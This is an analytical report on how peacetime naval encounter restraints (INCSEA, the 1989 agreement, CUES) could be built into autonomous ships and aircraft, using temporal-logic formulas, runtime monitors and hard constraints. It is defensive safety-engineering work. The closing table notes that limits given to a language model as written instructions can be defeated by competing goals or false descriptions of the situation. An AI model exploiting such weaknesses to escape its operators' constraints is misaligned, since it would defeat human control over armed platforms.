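# Building Military Encounter Restraints into Autonomous Ships and Aircraft

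## What the encounter agreements ask of ships and aircraft

Encounter restraints are agreed limits on threatening behaviour when forces of different states meet in peacetime. They go beyond the duty to avoid collision. A warship can keep a safe distance from a foreign frigate and still train its guns on it, shine a searchlight into its bridge or send a helicopter to perform stunts over its deck. The restraints are meant to stop such conduct. Navies and air forces wrote them for crews, but more and more military ships and aircraft now operate with nobody aboard, and some choose their own movements for hours at a time. Whether designers can build the restraints into these machines firmly enough to prevent accidental threats to another state's forces depends first on what the agreements contain.

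Military encounters are routine in peacetime because any navy may sail the high seas. Warships shadow one another's exercises, patrol aircraft fly past to photograph foreign decks, and fighters inspect bombers near their coasts. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews turned these encounters into contests. Soviet destroyers scraped against the US destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier Essex. The two governments opened talks, and the agreement they signed in 1972 became the model for most later encounter agreements.

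### Why an aimed weapon can draw fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a force may shoot. Those of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, annexed to the Naval War College's *Annotated Supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (1997), allow a response in self-defence to either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force. A captain may therefore lawfully fire before the other side does.

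The two differ in how anyone comes to know of them. A hostile act is an event, and a crew can usually tell that it has happened. Hostile intent is an inference. An officer draws it from a contact's course and speed, the direction its weapons point, the kind of radar signal it sends out and whether it answers the radio. (A contact is any ship or aircraft that one's own sensors have detected and are tracking.)

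Aiming a weapon counts heavily as evidence of hostile intent because it is the last step before firing. An attacker detects a target, identifies it, tracks it, points a weapon and fires, and the firing takes almost no time. A naval shell leaves the barrel at around 800 metres per second, so a frigate four kilometres away has five or six seconds between the flash and the impact. A captain who waits for the shot loses most of the chance to prevent the hit.

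Crews have made deadly mistakes both by failing to recognize an attack and by seeing one where there was none. In May 1987, in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the US frigate Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as an attacker, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, also in the Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. Under encounter restraints, observers must still judge whether an attack is coming, but they see less misleading evidence if, for example, both navies keep their guns pointed away from each other.

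When navies have promised not to aim at each other, a gun that swings towards a frigate is a stronger sign of attack than it would be if navies routinely aimed at each other. If an autonomous machine swings its gun towards the frigate by mistake, the crew is therefore more likely to think it is attacking.

### What the texts forbid and what they only advise

The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) is legally binding. It aims to reduce harassment and "navigational one-upmanship" between American and former Soviet units operating close to each other, according to the naval law handbook shared by the US Marine Corps, Navy and Coast Guard (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022). The agreement applies to all waters beyond the territorial sea and to international airspace. Russia and Ukraine both succeeded the Soviet Union as parties.

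Under the agreement, a ship of one party "shall not" stage a mock attack on a ship of the other by pointing weapons at it, whether these are guns, torpedo tubes or missile launchers. The same ban covers launching objects towards passing ships and lighting up their navigation bridges. Aircraft commanders must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with the greatest caution, especially ships that are launching or landing aircraft. They "shall not permit" simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or the hazardous dropping of objects near them.

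Other INCSEA clauses, such as those on movement, are much looser. According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, a ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision and must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships it watches, and a ship near a formation must not hinder the formation's manoeuvres. An instrument can measure the direction of a gun barrel but not whether one ship is embarrassing another.

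In May 1973 the parties added a protocol, which grew out of the first meeting of the committee that reviews the agreement, according to the research group FAS. The protocol again uses "shall not" to extend the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships, and it also bans dropping objects near them in a hazardous way. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements between Moscow and eleven other NATO members, including Britain in 1986.

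Navies enforce INCSEA by discussing incidents with each other. Their delegations meet each year to do this, as they did in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). How well the system works depends on how well units report incidents. In a 2022 message to the fleet, the U.S. Navy complained that units were underreporting incidents with Russian forces, which they must report within 15 days, and that this weakened the American position at the annual talks.

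The superpowers signed another binding agreement, on dangerous military activities, in June 1989. Its official text, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four things: accidental entry into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, hampering the other side in a jointly designated "special caution area", and harmful interference with command and control networks. The drafting differs from INCSEA's. Each state "shall take necessary measures directed toward preventing" these activities, and the agreement then sets out procedures for the people on the spot. Personnel who intend to use a laser that could hurt the other side's people or equipment must try to notify them first and must take safety precautions. If they receive a complaint, they must investigate and switch the laser off if it could do harm. The procedure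 for interference with command networks is similar, except that the side suffering it "may" complain, and the side causing it must then act quickly to stop it.

A machine can do half of this well. A state that fits an uncrewed vessel with an interlock, a device that keeps the laser off whenever a foreign ship lies in the beam's path, has plainly taken a measure directed toward prevention. The rest needs a person to answer the radio and look into complaints. Article VIII of the agreement also leaves the right of self-defence unchanged, so any limit a designer derives from the agreement has to be compatible with that right.

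The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, or CUES, has the widest membership and the softest wording. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of Pacific navies, adopted it at Qingdao in China on 22 April 2014, and the U.S. Marine Corps handbook lists 21 participants, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Paragraph 2.8.1 holds its restraints. In the bilingual transcription *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), the list opens with the words "Actions the prudent commander might generally avoid include", and five items follow:

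- simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles, fire-control radars, torpedo tubes or other weapons towards ships or aircraft
- firing signal rockets, weapons or other objects towards them, except in distress
- shining lights into navigation bridges or cockpits
- using lasers in a way that harms people or damages equipment
- aerobatics and simulated attacks near ships

The transcription is unofficial and has typing errors, but two accounts from the time of adoption match it on the central item. Zhou (2014), in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, lists guns, missiles and fire-control radars in the same order, and Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* says the code "advises" commanders against aiming them.

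This list covers more than INCSEA's, adding lasers, cockpits and fire-control radar (a radar, or radar mode, that tracks a target precisely enough to guide a weapon). But CUES does not prohibit any of the five acts. The words "might" and "generally" leave room for a commander to do them anyway, and the sentence before the list only tells commanders to consider the consequences of acts that others could misinterpret. Three paragraphs of the code state that it is not legally binding, and the U.S. Pacific Fleet made the same point when it announced the code's adoption. A government that accuses another of breaking CUES by aiming a radar, as has happened in disputes over radar lock, can fairly call the act imprudent by the code's standard but cannot point to a rule that the act broke.

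CUES also applies only when naval ships or aircraft of different states meet "casually or unexpectedly". For planned contact, it refers units to whatever procedures their national commands have agreed. A ship with orders to shadow a frigate does not meet it casually. The journal article *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that CUES covers only naval craft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement ships and aircraft.

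The United States and China added a memorandum in November 2014, also without legal force. According to the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, its annex on surface ships discourages simulated attacks, acrobatics, discharging weapons, shining lights on bridges and cockpits, using lasers, unsafe approaches by small craft, and any other action that the other side's crews could interpret as threatening. Whether an action falls under that last item depends entirely on how the observer sees it. A 2015 annex covers encounters between aircraft, including intercepts. The Center for Maritime Strategy describes the memorandum as still in effect. In October 2018, the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted voluntary Guidelines for Air Military Encounters, which concentrate on safe separation, radio contact and professional flying when military aircraft meet by chance.

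| Act | Agreement | Verb | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating attack by aiming weapons; launching objects towards passing ships; lighting up bridges | INCSEA, 1972 | "shall not" | Ships of the parties | Binding |
| Simulated attacks; aerobatics over ships; hazardous drops | INCSEA, 1972 | "shall not permit" | Commanders of aircraft | Binding |
| Simulated attacks on non-military ships; hazardous drops near them | INCSEA protocol, 1973 | "shall not" | Military ships and aircraft | Binding |
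| Laser use that could cause harm | Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | "shall take necessary measures"; "shall attempt to notify" | The state; its personnel | Binding |
| Harmful interference with command networks | Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | "shall take expeditious measures to terminate" | Personnel causing it | Binding |
| Aiming weapons or fire-control radar; firing objects; lights; harmful lasers; aerobatics near ships | CUES, 2014 | "might generally avoid" | "The prudent commander" | Not binding |
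| Simulated attacks; acrobatics; lasers; unsafe approaches by small craft | US-China memorandum, 2014 | "discourage" (US handbook's summary) | US and Chinese surface vessels | Not binding |
| Unsafe separation; unprofessional flying | ASEAN guidelines, 2018 | Recommendation | Military aircrews | Voluntary |

For an engineer, the verb in the third column matters more than the binding status in the last. A navy can turn a non-binding rule into a fixed limit in its own machines, though it then holds itself to more than it promised. A designer can convert "shall not" directly into a limit, but "might generally avoid" depends on a person recognising the unusual case in which aiming is justified. When nobody is aboard, the designer has to either drop the exception or decide who will make that judgement.

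### Which uncrewed craft the agreements cover

The duty to avoid collision clearly applies to uncrewed ships. The 1972 collision regulations, known as COLREGS, define a vessel as any watercraft that can serve as transport on water, and the U.S. Marine Corps handbook states without qualification that the regulations will govern uncrewed systems that are vessels. Kraska, in *2022년 해군 작전법에 관한 지휘관 지침서와 무인자율주행함*, calls the role of uncrewed autonomous ships the most important change in the handbook's 2022 edition. The restraint clauses are harder to apply to such craft, to a degree that varies by agreement.

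Of the agreements, INCSEA fits uncrewed ships and aircraft least well. It requires a warship to have identifying markings, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. The general law of the sea uses nearly the same test, which the international lawyer Ronzitti traces from a 1958 convention to Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An uncrewed ship may have an officer in command ashore, but whether it has a crew is open to argument. It might still qualify as a naval auxiliary, which INCSEA also covers without mentioning a crew. INCSEA covers only "manned" military aircraft, so its ban on aerobatics over ships, read literally, does not apply to a small uncrewed aircraft flying over a frigate. The frigate's government could argue that the ship that released the aircraft broke the rule against launching an "object" in the direction of a passing ship,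 but the drafters of 1972 are very unlikely to have meant that.

The 1989 agreement is broader, probably by accident. It defines a ship as any warship or auxiliary of the armed forces, and an aircraft as any military aircraft other than a spacecraft, and neither definition refers to people aboard.

CUES explicitly counts an "unmanned aerial system" as a naval aircraft but has no equivalent provision for ships. It defines a naval ship as a warship, an auxiliary or a submarine. Here too, an uncrewed vessel could qualify as an auxiliary, because the code defines that category by who owns or controls the vessel and what it does. Counting as a naval aircraft has a limited effect, however, because paragraph 2.8.1 falls under the heading "Assurance Measures for Naval Ships" and is addressed to commanding officers and masters. An uncrewed aircraft is clearly something a prudent commander would avoid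 aiming at, but the code covers the aircraft's own conduct only through the officer whose ship launched it.

All these documents address their rules to people. INCSEA forbids aircraft commanders to "permit" a simulated attack, which presupposes someone who could refuse. CUES includes the crew's state of training among the factors that determine a safe distance. The 1989 agreement defines its "Commander" broadly, as the individual with authority to command or lead a ship or aircraft, and does not require that individual to be aboard. For a remotely controlled craft, this is presumably the operator or the operator's superior, but for an autonomous one it may be an officer who approved the mission the day before and is not watching when the gun moves.

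None of this gives a navy much reason to treat its uncrewed craft as exempt. If one of them aims a gun at a foreign frigate, the frigate's captain will decide what that means without checking whether the agreement's definitions cover the craft, and the people aboard are in as much danger as if the gun were on a crewed ship.

### An autonomous platform and its hard constraints

An uncrewed platform is a ship or aircraft with nobody aboard, whether people steer it remotely or software steers it. It is autonomous if its software chooses its movements or actions for some period. As an example, an imaginary patrol vessel of this kind carries a gun on a motor-driven mount, a radar and a small uncrewed aircraft. It has orders to patrol a stretch of international waters and identify every contact it finds. It meets a foreign frigate. The two states are at peace, and neither vessel has orders to threaten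 the other.

The vessel's equipment falls into four groups. Its sensors are the radar, cameras and radio receivers, and tracking software merges their output into a list of contacts, each with an estimated position, course, speed and type. All of these estimates carry some error. Planning software uses the list and the mission orders to choose which contact to examine, what route to follow and when to launch the aircraft. Actuators turn these decisions into motion. They are the rudder, the engines, the motors that train and elevate the gun, and the aircraft's rotors. Emitters send out energy, and include the radio, the lights, a laser rangefinder and the radar, which is also a sensor.

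The frigate's crew can observe only the last two groups. They can see a ship turn, a gun swing or an aircraft take off, and they can detect a radar signal, but they can't see the planner's reasons for any of these actions.

Most planning software works by scoring options. In a simple form it picks the command *u* with the lowest total cost

J(u) = a·T(u) + b·L(u) + c·P(u)

where *T* is the time the task takes, *L* is the information the vessel fails to gather, *P* is a penalty for pointing the gun near the frigate, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the designers set. This makes the restraint a preference. Suppose that pointing the gun at the frigate costs 50 units in penalty and saves 60 units of lost information, because the vessel obtains a better look at an unidentified ship. The planner will then point the gun. Designers can raise *c*, but some mission they did not foresee may raise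 the other side of the balance too.

A hard constraint is a limit that the system enforces regardless of what the mission software computes. The planner picks the best command from an allowed set, which excludes any command that points the gun at the frigate, however much information that command would gain. Designers usually also want a check that is independent of the planner, in case the planner is faulty. This check is done by a runtime monitor, a small separate program or circuit that examines each command before it takes effect and blocks or replaces forbidden ones. But the monitor relies on the vessel's sensors for the frigate's position, so if that position is wrong, the gun could still point at the frigate even when the monitor works perfectly.

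### Four routes to an unintended threat

The patrol vessel can threaten the frigate in several ways without anyone intending it, and a hard constraint helps more with some of these than with others.

A software fault is the simplest case. Gun mounts commonly take their angles relative to the ship's bow, while charts and contact lists use bearings from true north. If a programmer confuses the two in one function and the vessel is heading due east, a command to park the gun facing forward will point it 90 degrees to one side, where the frigate is, even though the planner never selected a target. A check on the mount's actual direction, in separate code that does not share the error, would catch this. Such faults are the strongest argument for hard constraints.

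A threat can also arise as a side effect of a legitimate task, even when all the code works as intended. On many remotely operated guns, the best camera sits on the mount and looks along the barrel. When the vessel follows its orders to identify contacts and turns this camera on the frigate, the gun turns too. The planner may also switch the radar to its most precise tracking mode to estimate the frigate's course better, and a receiver on the frigate then reports fire-control radar. A human gunner would know how this looks from the other ship, but the planner has no representation of it unless a designer supplies one. Hard constraints can prevent these threats too, but each one removes an option that is useful to the mission. If the vessel may not point its gun at the frigate, it will need another camera or have to accept a poorer picture.

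Misreading by the observer is a different problem, because it can happen even when the platform has kept every limit. Suppose the small aircraft takes off to photograph the frigate from a lawful distance. For its first half-minute it flies straight towards the ship, as a one-way attack drone would, and nobody replies when the frigate calls on the radio. If the crew in the frigate's operations room mistake this for an attack, the error is theirs, and the patrol vessel's designers have no control over them. The designers can make the error less likely with wider distances, indirect approach paths and an automatic radio reply, but they cannot prove that no observer will ever take alarm. The clause in the US-China memorandum on actions that others could interpret as threatening therefore cannot become a hard constraint as written.

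An autonomous patrol vessel may also react to provocation. If the frigate's helicopter makes a fast pass at the vessel, or the frigate trains its own gun, any self-protection software on the vessel may respond as its designers intended, by tracking the helicopter with its most precise radar and bringing the gun round. Each step is defensible as preparation for self-defence, but it also gives the frigate's captain more evidence of hostile intent. If the frigate's defences are automated too, the exchange can run through several steps before a person on either side has understood the one that started it. A hard constraint that holds the vessel's gun still could stop the escalation, but it would also hold the gun still if the helicopter's pass were the start of a real attack, which the agreements preserve the right to answer. In these cases, therefore, the strength of the constraint matters less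 than who may lift it and on what evidence.

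## Writing the restraints as conditions a machine can check

A runtime monitor can only compare numbers, such as the direction of a gun barrel and the bearing of a frigate, so it cannot apply a sentence like "do not simulate attacks". Somebody has to turn each clause into a numerical comparison, which means settling several questions that the diplomats left open.

### The six parts of a requirement

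Engineers have already faced this problem with road traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides the work into codification, which turns a legal sentence into a logical formula, and concretization, which gives every term in the formula a measurable meaning. It splits each rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the vehicle must do, with exceptions placed in the premise. For encounter restraints, codification is fairly easy, and most of the difficulty lies in concretization.

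A designer has to name six things to turn a restraint into a requirement. For the CUES item on simulating attacks by aiming guns, applied to the patrol vessel, they could be:

- the act: pointing the gun
- the protected object: any ship or aircraft the vessel encounters
- the trigger: the start of an encounter
- the measurable quantity: the angle at the gun mount between the barrel and a straight line to the contact
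- the threshold: the smallest angle the designer will accept
- the exception: a release, meaning an order from someone entitled to lift the restraint

The prohibited act is hard to define because the clause can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, it covers aiming only when the aiming imitates an attack, so a vessel may turn its gun camera on the frigate to read her name. On a broad reading, any aiming counts as simulating an attack. The designer can measure compliance only under the broad reading, because software has no intention that an investigator could examine, and the frigate's crew could not see one anyway.

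The angle condition can also be broken when nobody has aimed the gun. If the gun is at rest, pointing over the bow, and the frigate crosses ahead, the angle falls to zero. A monitor that enforces the condition must then swing the gun away, and the moving barrel may alarm the frigate's crew more than a still one would. The designer can add the resting position to the exceptions or accept the extra movement.

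### The aiming clause in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each such quantity is a signal. The signal here is the angle *θ*. If *g* is an arrow of length one along the barrel and *c* is an arrow of length one from the mount to the contact, then

θ = arccos(g · c)

which is 0 degrees when the barrel points straight at the contact and 180 degrees when it points directly away. A predicate compares a signal with a fixed number and comes out true or false. The predicate for the gun is θ ≥ θ_min, where θ_min is the threshold.

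Two more statements describe the situation. *E* is true while an encounter with the contact is on, and *R* is true while a release is in force. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The letter *G*, for "globally", means that whatever follows it holds at every moment. The whole requirement is

G[(E ∧ ¬R) → (θ ≥ θ_min)]

The formula requires that at all times, if an encounter is on and no release is in force, then the angle between the gun and the contact is at least the minimum. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the formula does not restrict the gun when there is no encounter. The vessel needs one copy of the formula for each contact and must satisfy them all at once.

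STL can also express time limits. The letter *F* means "at some moment", and its subscript gives the period in seconds. If the designer replaces the last part of the formula with F_[0,2](θ ≥ θ_min), the barrel may enter the forbidden range of angles but must leave it within two seconds. This lets the gun take the shorter way round when it swings from one side of the ship to the other, but it also lets the barrel sweep across the frigate's bridge.

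STL can give a true-or-false verdict and also a score, called robustness, for how much a signal meets or breaks the requirement by. If, for example, a gun must point at least 20 degrees away from the frigate, one whose closest aim is 27 degrees away scores +7, and one whose closest aim is 14 degrees away scores −6. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, rescale such scores to run from −1 to 1. Testers use the scores to find near misses and to choose the next simulation, a method that Torben and colleagues describe in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022).

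### What engineers had to add to the collision regulations

The collision regulations are the closest precedent, because they are also vaguely drafted and engineers have been turning them into formulas for several years. In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff (2021) published what they believe was the first version in temporal logic, the family of notations that includes STL. It covers six rules for engine-driven ships on the open sea in good visibility. Its crossing rule applies when a ship has another ship on its right on a collision course and the situation lasts a minute. The first ship must then make a clear turn to the right within two minutes, and the crossing situation must be over within three.

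Krasowski and Althoff ran the formulas over tracking data from more than 1,200 vessels off the US coast in January 2019. On average, 98% of the vessels obeyed every rule. This is some evidence that ordinary seamanship satisfies the formulas, although ships with so much room seldom come near the limits. The check relied on the position and speed that merchant ships broadcast. A designer of encounter restraints could not easily repeat it, because warships do not broadcast where their guns are pointing.

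The regulations give a few of the numbers in these formulas, such as the angle that separates overtaking from crossing. The authors had to choose most of the others. They counted a ship as "head-on" if it was within 5 degrees of the bow, required a turn to reach 20 degrees so that other crews would notice it, and allowed a ship holding its course to wander by up to 10 degrees. They note in a footnote that the regulations give no head-on angle and that other researchers use either 5 or 10 degrees. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 in a later monitor for the same rule.

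Some phrases in the regulations could not be translated into conditions a machine can check. For example, a ship should act at the last minute if the other one fails to give way, but the regulations do not define how it should minimize the risk. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, therefore designed three emergency manoeuvres by hand and stated that they could not verify that these minimize the risk. They also found, in both of their papers, that the regulations can impose contradictory duties when three ships meet.

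Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the Norwegian ship-classification company DNV, reached a similar view of the regulations as a whole. They say terms like "ample time" and "safe distance" make direct translation infeasible, and they call their own parameter values suggestions. They also identified a possible legal error in the 2024 formulas, which can reclassify an overtaking ship as a crossing ship when the angle between the two vessels changes, although the regulations forbid this until the overtaking ship is well clear. Such errors are easier to find in formal notation, where a lawyer and an engineer can check the same line, than in the weights of a planner's scoring function, where they could go unnoticed for years.

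The naval agreements omit some numbers because one side did not want them. The Soviet Union asked for fixed distances in INCSEA, and the US Navy refused. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that in 2018 Russia still wanted them and the US Navy still opposed them. An engineer who programs a fixed distance of 500 metres into a patrol vessel is therefore deciding something the negotiators failed to agree on.

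Instead of picking a threshold by hand, a designer can derive it from a definition of danger. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a study of road driving, danger begins when a car is closer than a calculated safety distance, which leaves few parameters to tune. Fuzzy logic is a less promising alternative. It replaces a sharp limit with a grade from 0 to 1, so that a distance can be, say, 0.7 safe. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes its use for safe passing distances. But a monitor must still pass or block each command, so the designer has to choose a limit for the grade instead.

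### How well the CUES items translate

The five items in the CUES list can take the same form as the aiming formula, each with its own quantity and threshold. The three give-way collision rules in Müller and colleagues' *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also share a template and differ mainly in their parameter values. The table splits the last CUES item in two because its halves translate into formulas very differently.

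| CUES item | What the machine measures | What the designer must supply | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rockets, weapons or other objects | Launch commands | Nothing, if the monitor blocks every launch; otherwise an angle | Easy |
| Aiming weapons | Angle between weapon and contact | A minimum angle | Good |
| Harmful use of lasers | Beam direction, power and distance | An exposure limit, which eye-safety standards provide | Good |
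| Lighting up bridges and cockpits | Beam direction and the position of the bridge or cockpit | A beam width and a margin | Fair |
| Aerobatics near ships | The aircraft's attitude, speed and distance from the ship | A list of manoeuvres and a distance | Fair |
| Simulated attacks near ships | Only indirect signs | A model of what the observer infers | Poor |

Firing is the easiest item to check because it is a single event started by a single command. The monitor can block every launch during an encounter, so it doesn't have to interpret "in the direction of". CUES makes an exception for distress signals, but a vessel with nobody aboard will rarely need it. The designer has to exempt the small aircraft, or the block would keep it on deck.

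A machine needs a distance to check whether something is "in the vicinity." CUES specifies the nautical mile as its unit of distance but never gives a distance. It lists seven factors for the safe separation between ships. A machine can measure several of them, such as visibility, traffic density and wind, but no sensor measures the last one, which is how well one understands what the other vessel intends to do.

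A designer can write the ban on simulated attacks in the same notation:

G[(E ∧ ¬R) → (p ≤ p_max)]

Here *p* is the probability that the patrol vessel is attacking, as judged by the frigate's crew. The formula is correct but unusable, because nobody on the patrol vessel's side can calculate *p*. It depends on the frigate's sensors, its captain's training and whether someone attacked a ship in the same waters last week. It also depends on the order and place of events. When an aircraft's radar switches from sweeping the sky to tracking a single ship, the ship's crew may be unconcerned if the aircraft is 300 kilometres away but may expect a missile if it is 50 kilometres away. Designers can limit only the signs they can measure, such as closing speed or time spent heading straight for the frigate.

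### The argument that these norms cannot be rules

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines the required conduct in advance. Under a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, someone must judge the conduct in its circumstances. CUES is clearly a standard because it relies on the judgment of a prudent commander, and a separate clause holds commanders to "the ordinary practice of seamen or airmen".

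One can argue from this that no formula will ever capture the restraints. They are meant to stop the other crew from wrongly believing that an attack has begun, and whether an act creates that belief depends on circumstances the drafters could not list. Any fixed number will therefore allow some alarming acts and forbid some harmless ones. A gun pointed 25 degrees away from a frigate is frightening if the vessel carrying it has just ignored three radio calls, but unremarkable if the two ships exercised together that morning. A crew that wants to intimidate can also learn from a published number exactly how far it can go.

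Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, asks whether autonomous merchant ships need quantified rules or whether "the ordinary practice of seamen" is specific enough. Porathe argues that an autonomous ship's behaviour must make sense to the people on other ships. A simulation by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that obeying a formula does not ensure that it will. Their test ship had to avoid one vessel while holding its course for another, and in one run it did so by first steaming in a full circle. It scored positively on every rule they tested, but watchkeepers on the other two ships would probably have wondered what it was doing.

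The usual reply is that a machine may follow a stricter rule than the text. The designer then needs only a rule that keeps the machine within what any prudent commander would accept, not a definition of prudence. If the gun never points within 20 degrees of any contact, nobody needs to ask whether aiming it was justified in a particular case. This reply is convincing for acts that a machine can leave out, as when the patrol vessel keeps its gun turned away, its laser off and its aircraft on deck.

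It is much less convincing for movement, because a ship always has some course and speed. If the frigate approaches from the left on a crossing course, the collision regulations normally require the patrol vessel to hold its course and speed, which brings the two ships closer. A strict rule against closing on warships would require it to turn away. The vessel cannot obey both rules, and it may break the one that would have prevented a collision.

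### What strictness costs

The best measurements of how much a hard constraint reduces performance come from navigation. In their 2024 work, Krasowski and Althoff used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to train programs that steer a simulated ship to a goal past one other vessel. One program only earned a better reward for obeying the collision rules. It reached the goal in 90.7% of the test scenarios, but it collided in 2.85% and also broke rules. Another program, both in training and afterwards, could choose only manoeuvres that a checker had already verified. It reached the goal in 86.3% of scenarios, with no collisions or rule violations.

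In another test, the checker was switched on only after the programs had been trained without it. The violations and collisions stopped, but the programs now reached the goal in only 44% to 48% of scenarios. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the checker forced them into situations that were rare in their training. The drop was much smaller in 49 encounters drawn from real traffic, at between two and five percentage points.

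These figures come from a simulator in which the software had the other ship's exact position, and they don't cover guns. But a patrol vessel could have the same problem. If its planner was designed without the aiming limit, it will keep requesting the gun camera, the monitor will keep blocking the request, and the contact will remain unidentified. Including the limit in the planner's design would let it use a mast camera from the start.

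A strict aiming rule has other drawbacks that no planner can avoid. If the gun must point at least 20 degrees away from any ship, each nearby ship blocks 40 degrees of the horizon. Nine evenly spaced fishing boats would block all of it, and the gun could only point upwards. An opponent who learns the rule can exploit it, for example by placing two harmless boats where they keep the gun from pointing at the path of a third. The vessel also loses a few seconds turning its gun if it has to defend itself.

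### What should switch the restraint on

CUES applies to casual or unexpected meetings, which is a poor trigger for a machine because sensors cannot detect whether a meeting is casual. A vessel that dropped its restraints during planned contact could also aim at any frigate it had orders to shadow. INCSEA has no such condition. A designer can instead apply the restraints whenever a protected contact is within a set range, but must then decide which contacts to protect.

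The narrow choice is to restrain the vessel only towards ships and aircraft that it has recognised as foreign and military. This follows the wording of CUES and leaves the gun unrestricted at most other times. The typical error is to mistake a frigate for a merchant ship, at night or at long range, and point the gun at her. If the vessel's best camera sits on the gun mount, the vessel would also have to point the gun at a contact to find out whether it may do so. The narrow choice is not enough for parties to INCSEA, because the 1973 protocol extends the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. Like CUES, it also omits coast guards and civilian vessels acting for a state. An article summarized in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* counts these civilian vessels, too, among the main harassers.

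The broad choice is to restrain the vessel towards every contact it has not confirmed as friendly, for instance through a coded radio reply. This protects an unidentified frigate by default. The typical error is then to restrain the gun against something that deserves no protection, such as a small boat packed with explosives. In busy waters, the restraints would also apply almost all the time, and operators might receive so many release requests that they began to approve them without much thought.

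Suppose the vessel meets 200 contacts on each patrol, of which five are foreign warships and ten are friendly. If the restraint covers only contacts recognised as foreign warships, and the vessel recognises 95% of them, it leaves one warship unprotected every four patrols on average. If the restraint covers every contact not confirmed as friendly, and the vessel wrongly confirms one foreign warship in a thousand, it leaves one unprotected every 200 patrols. The broader rule also restricts aiming the gun at 185 other contacts on each patrol, nearly all of them harmless. That trade-off seems good in peacetime, when the vessel has little legitimate reason to aim at anyone, provided a person can lift the restraint quickly.

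The designer can base the trigger range on the danger the gun poses. If the gun reaches 4 kilometres, a helicopter approaches at 80 metres per second and the gun needs five seconds to swing clear, the restraint should begin at 4.4 kilometres or more. The frigate's crew may not know how far the gun reaches, which is a reason to add a generous margin.

Errors in position matter here as well. Dietrich and colleagues tested three ways of detecting an encounter with model ships in a laboratory pool. When the ships met head-on in waves, a monitor that predicted a single path for the other ship missed two encounters out of eight, and three of the eight ended in collision. One that used only the ships' current positions and speeds missed one in ten and sometimes reacted too early. A third monitor used a set of positions the other ship might plausibly reach, and detected all eight encounters without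 a collision. The samples are small, but the method suits the aiming clause. The vessel would treat the encounter as under way if any plausible position of the frigate lay within range, and would keep its gun pointed away from all of them.

A restraint on aiming should start as soon as the contact might be in range, without the initial delay used in the collision formulas. To prevent needless turns, those formulas require an encounter to persist before the ship must respond, for 60 seconds in Krasowski and Althoff's versions. The same delay in a restraint on aiming would leave the gun free to point at the frigate for the first minute, when her crew know least about the vessel. The waiting period should come at the end instead, so that the restraint stays on if the radar track drops out briefly.

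## Choosing where in the system to enforce a restraint

A formula for the aiming restraint has no effect until some part of the patrol vessel enforces it, and designers can enforce it in six places. At one extreme, they leave the gun off the vessel, so software has no gun to aim. At the other, they write the restraint into the instructions of a language model (software that learns from text and responds to written requests) and rely on the model to comply. The table lists the six places from the hardest enforcement to the softest.

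| Place | How it works | What defeats it | Cost to the mission | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware left off | The vessel has no gun, or no motor to turn it | Someone refits the part | The whole function, including self-defence | Look at the vessel |
| Physical interlock | A pin or power switch holds the gun still until a release arrives | A stuck switch; a turn of the vessel that carries the locked gun with it | Seconds or minutes of delay | Test every state of the device |
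| Runtime monitor | A separate program or chip blocks forbidden commands | A wrong position for the contact; a bad backup action | Blocked tasks and early interventions | Prove the small program correct, then attack it in trials |
| Limit inside the planner | The planner searches only among permitted commands | A bug or an update in the planner | Slower or poorer ways of doing some tasks | Review and simulate the whole planner |
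| Penalty in training | Learning software scores lower for forbidden acts | A situation missing from training; a larger reward | Small | Many trial runs |
| Written instruction | Text tells a language model what to avoid | A competing goal; a false description of the situation | Small | Many trial runs |

### Leaving the gun off or locking it

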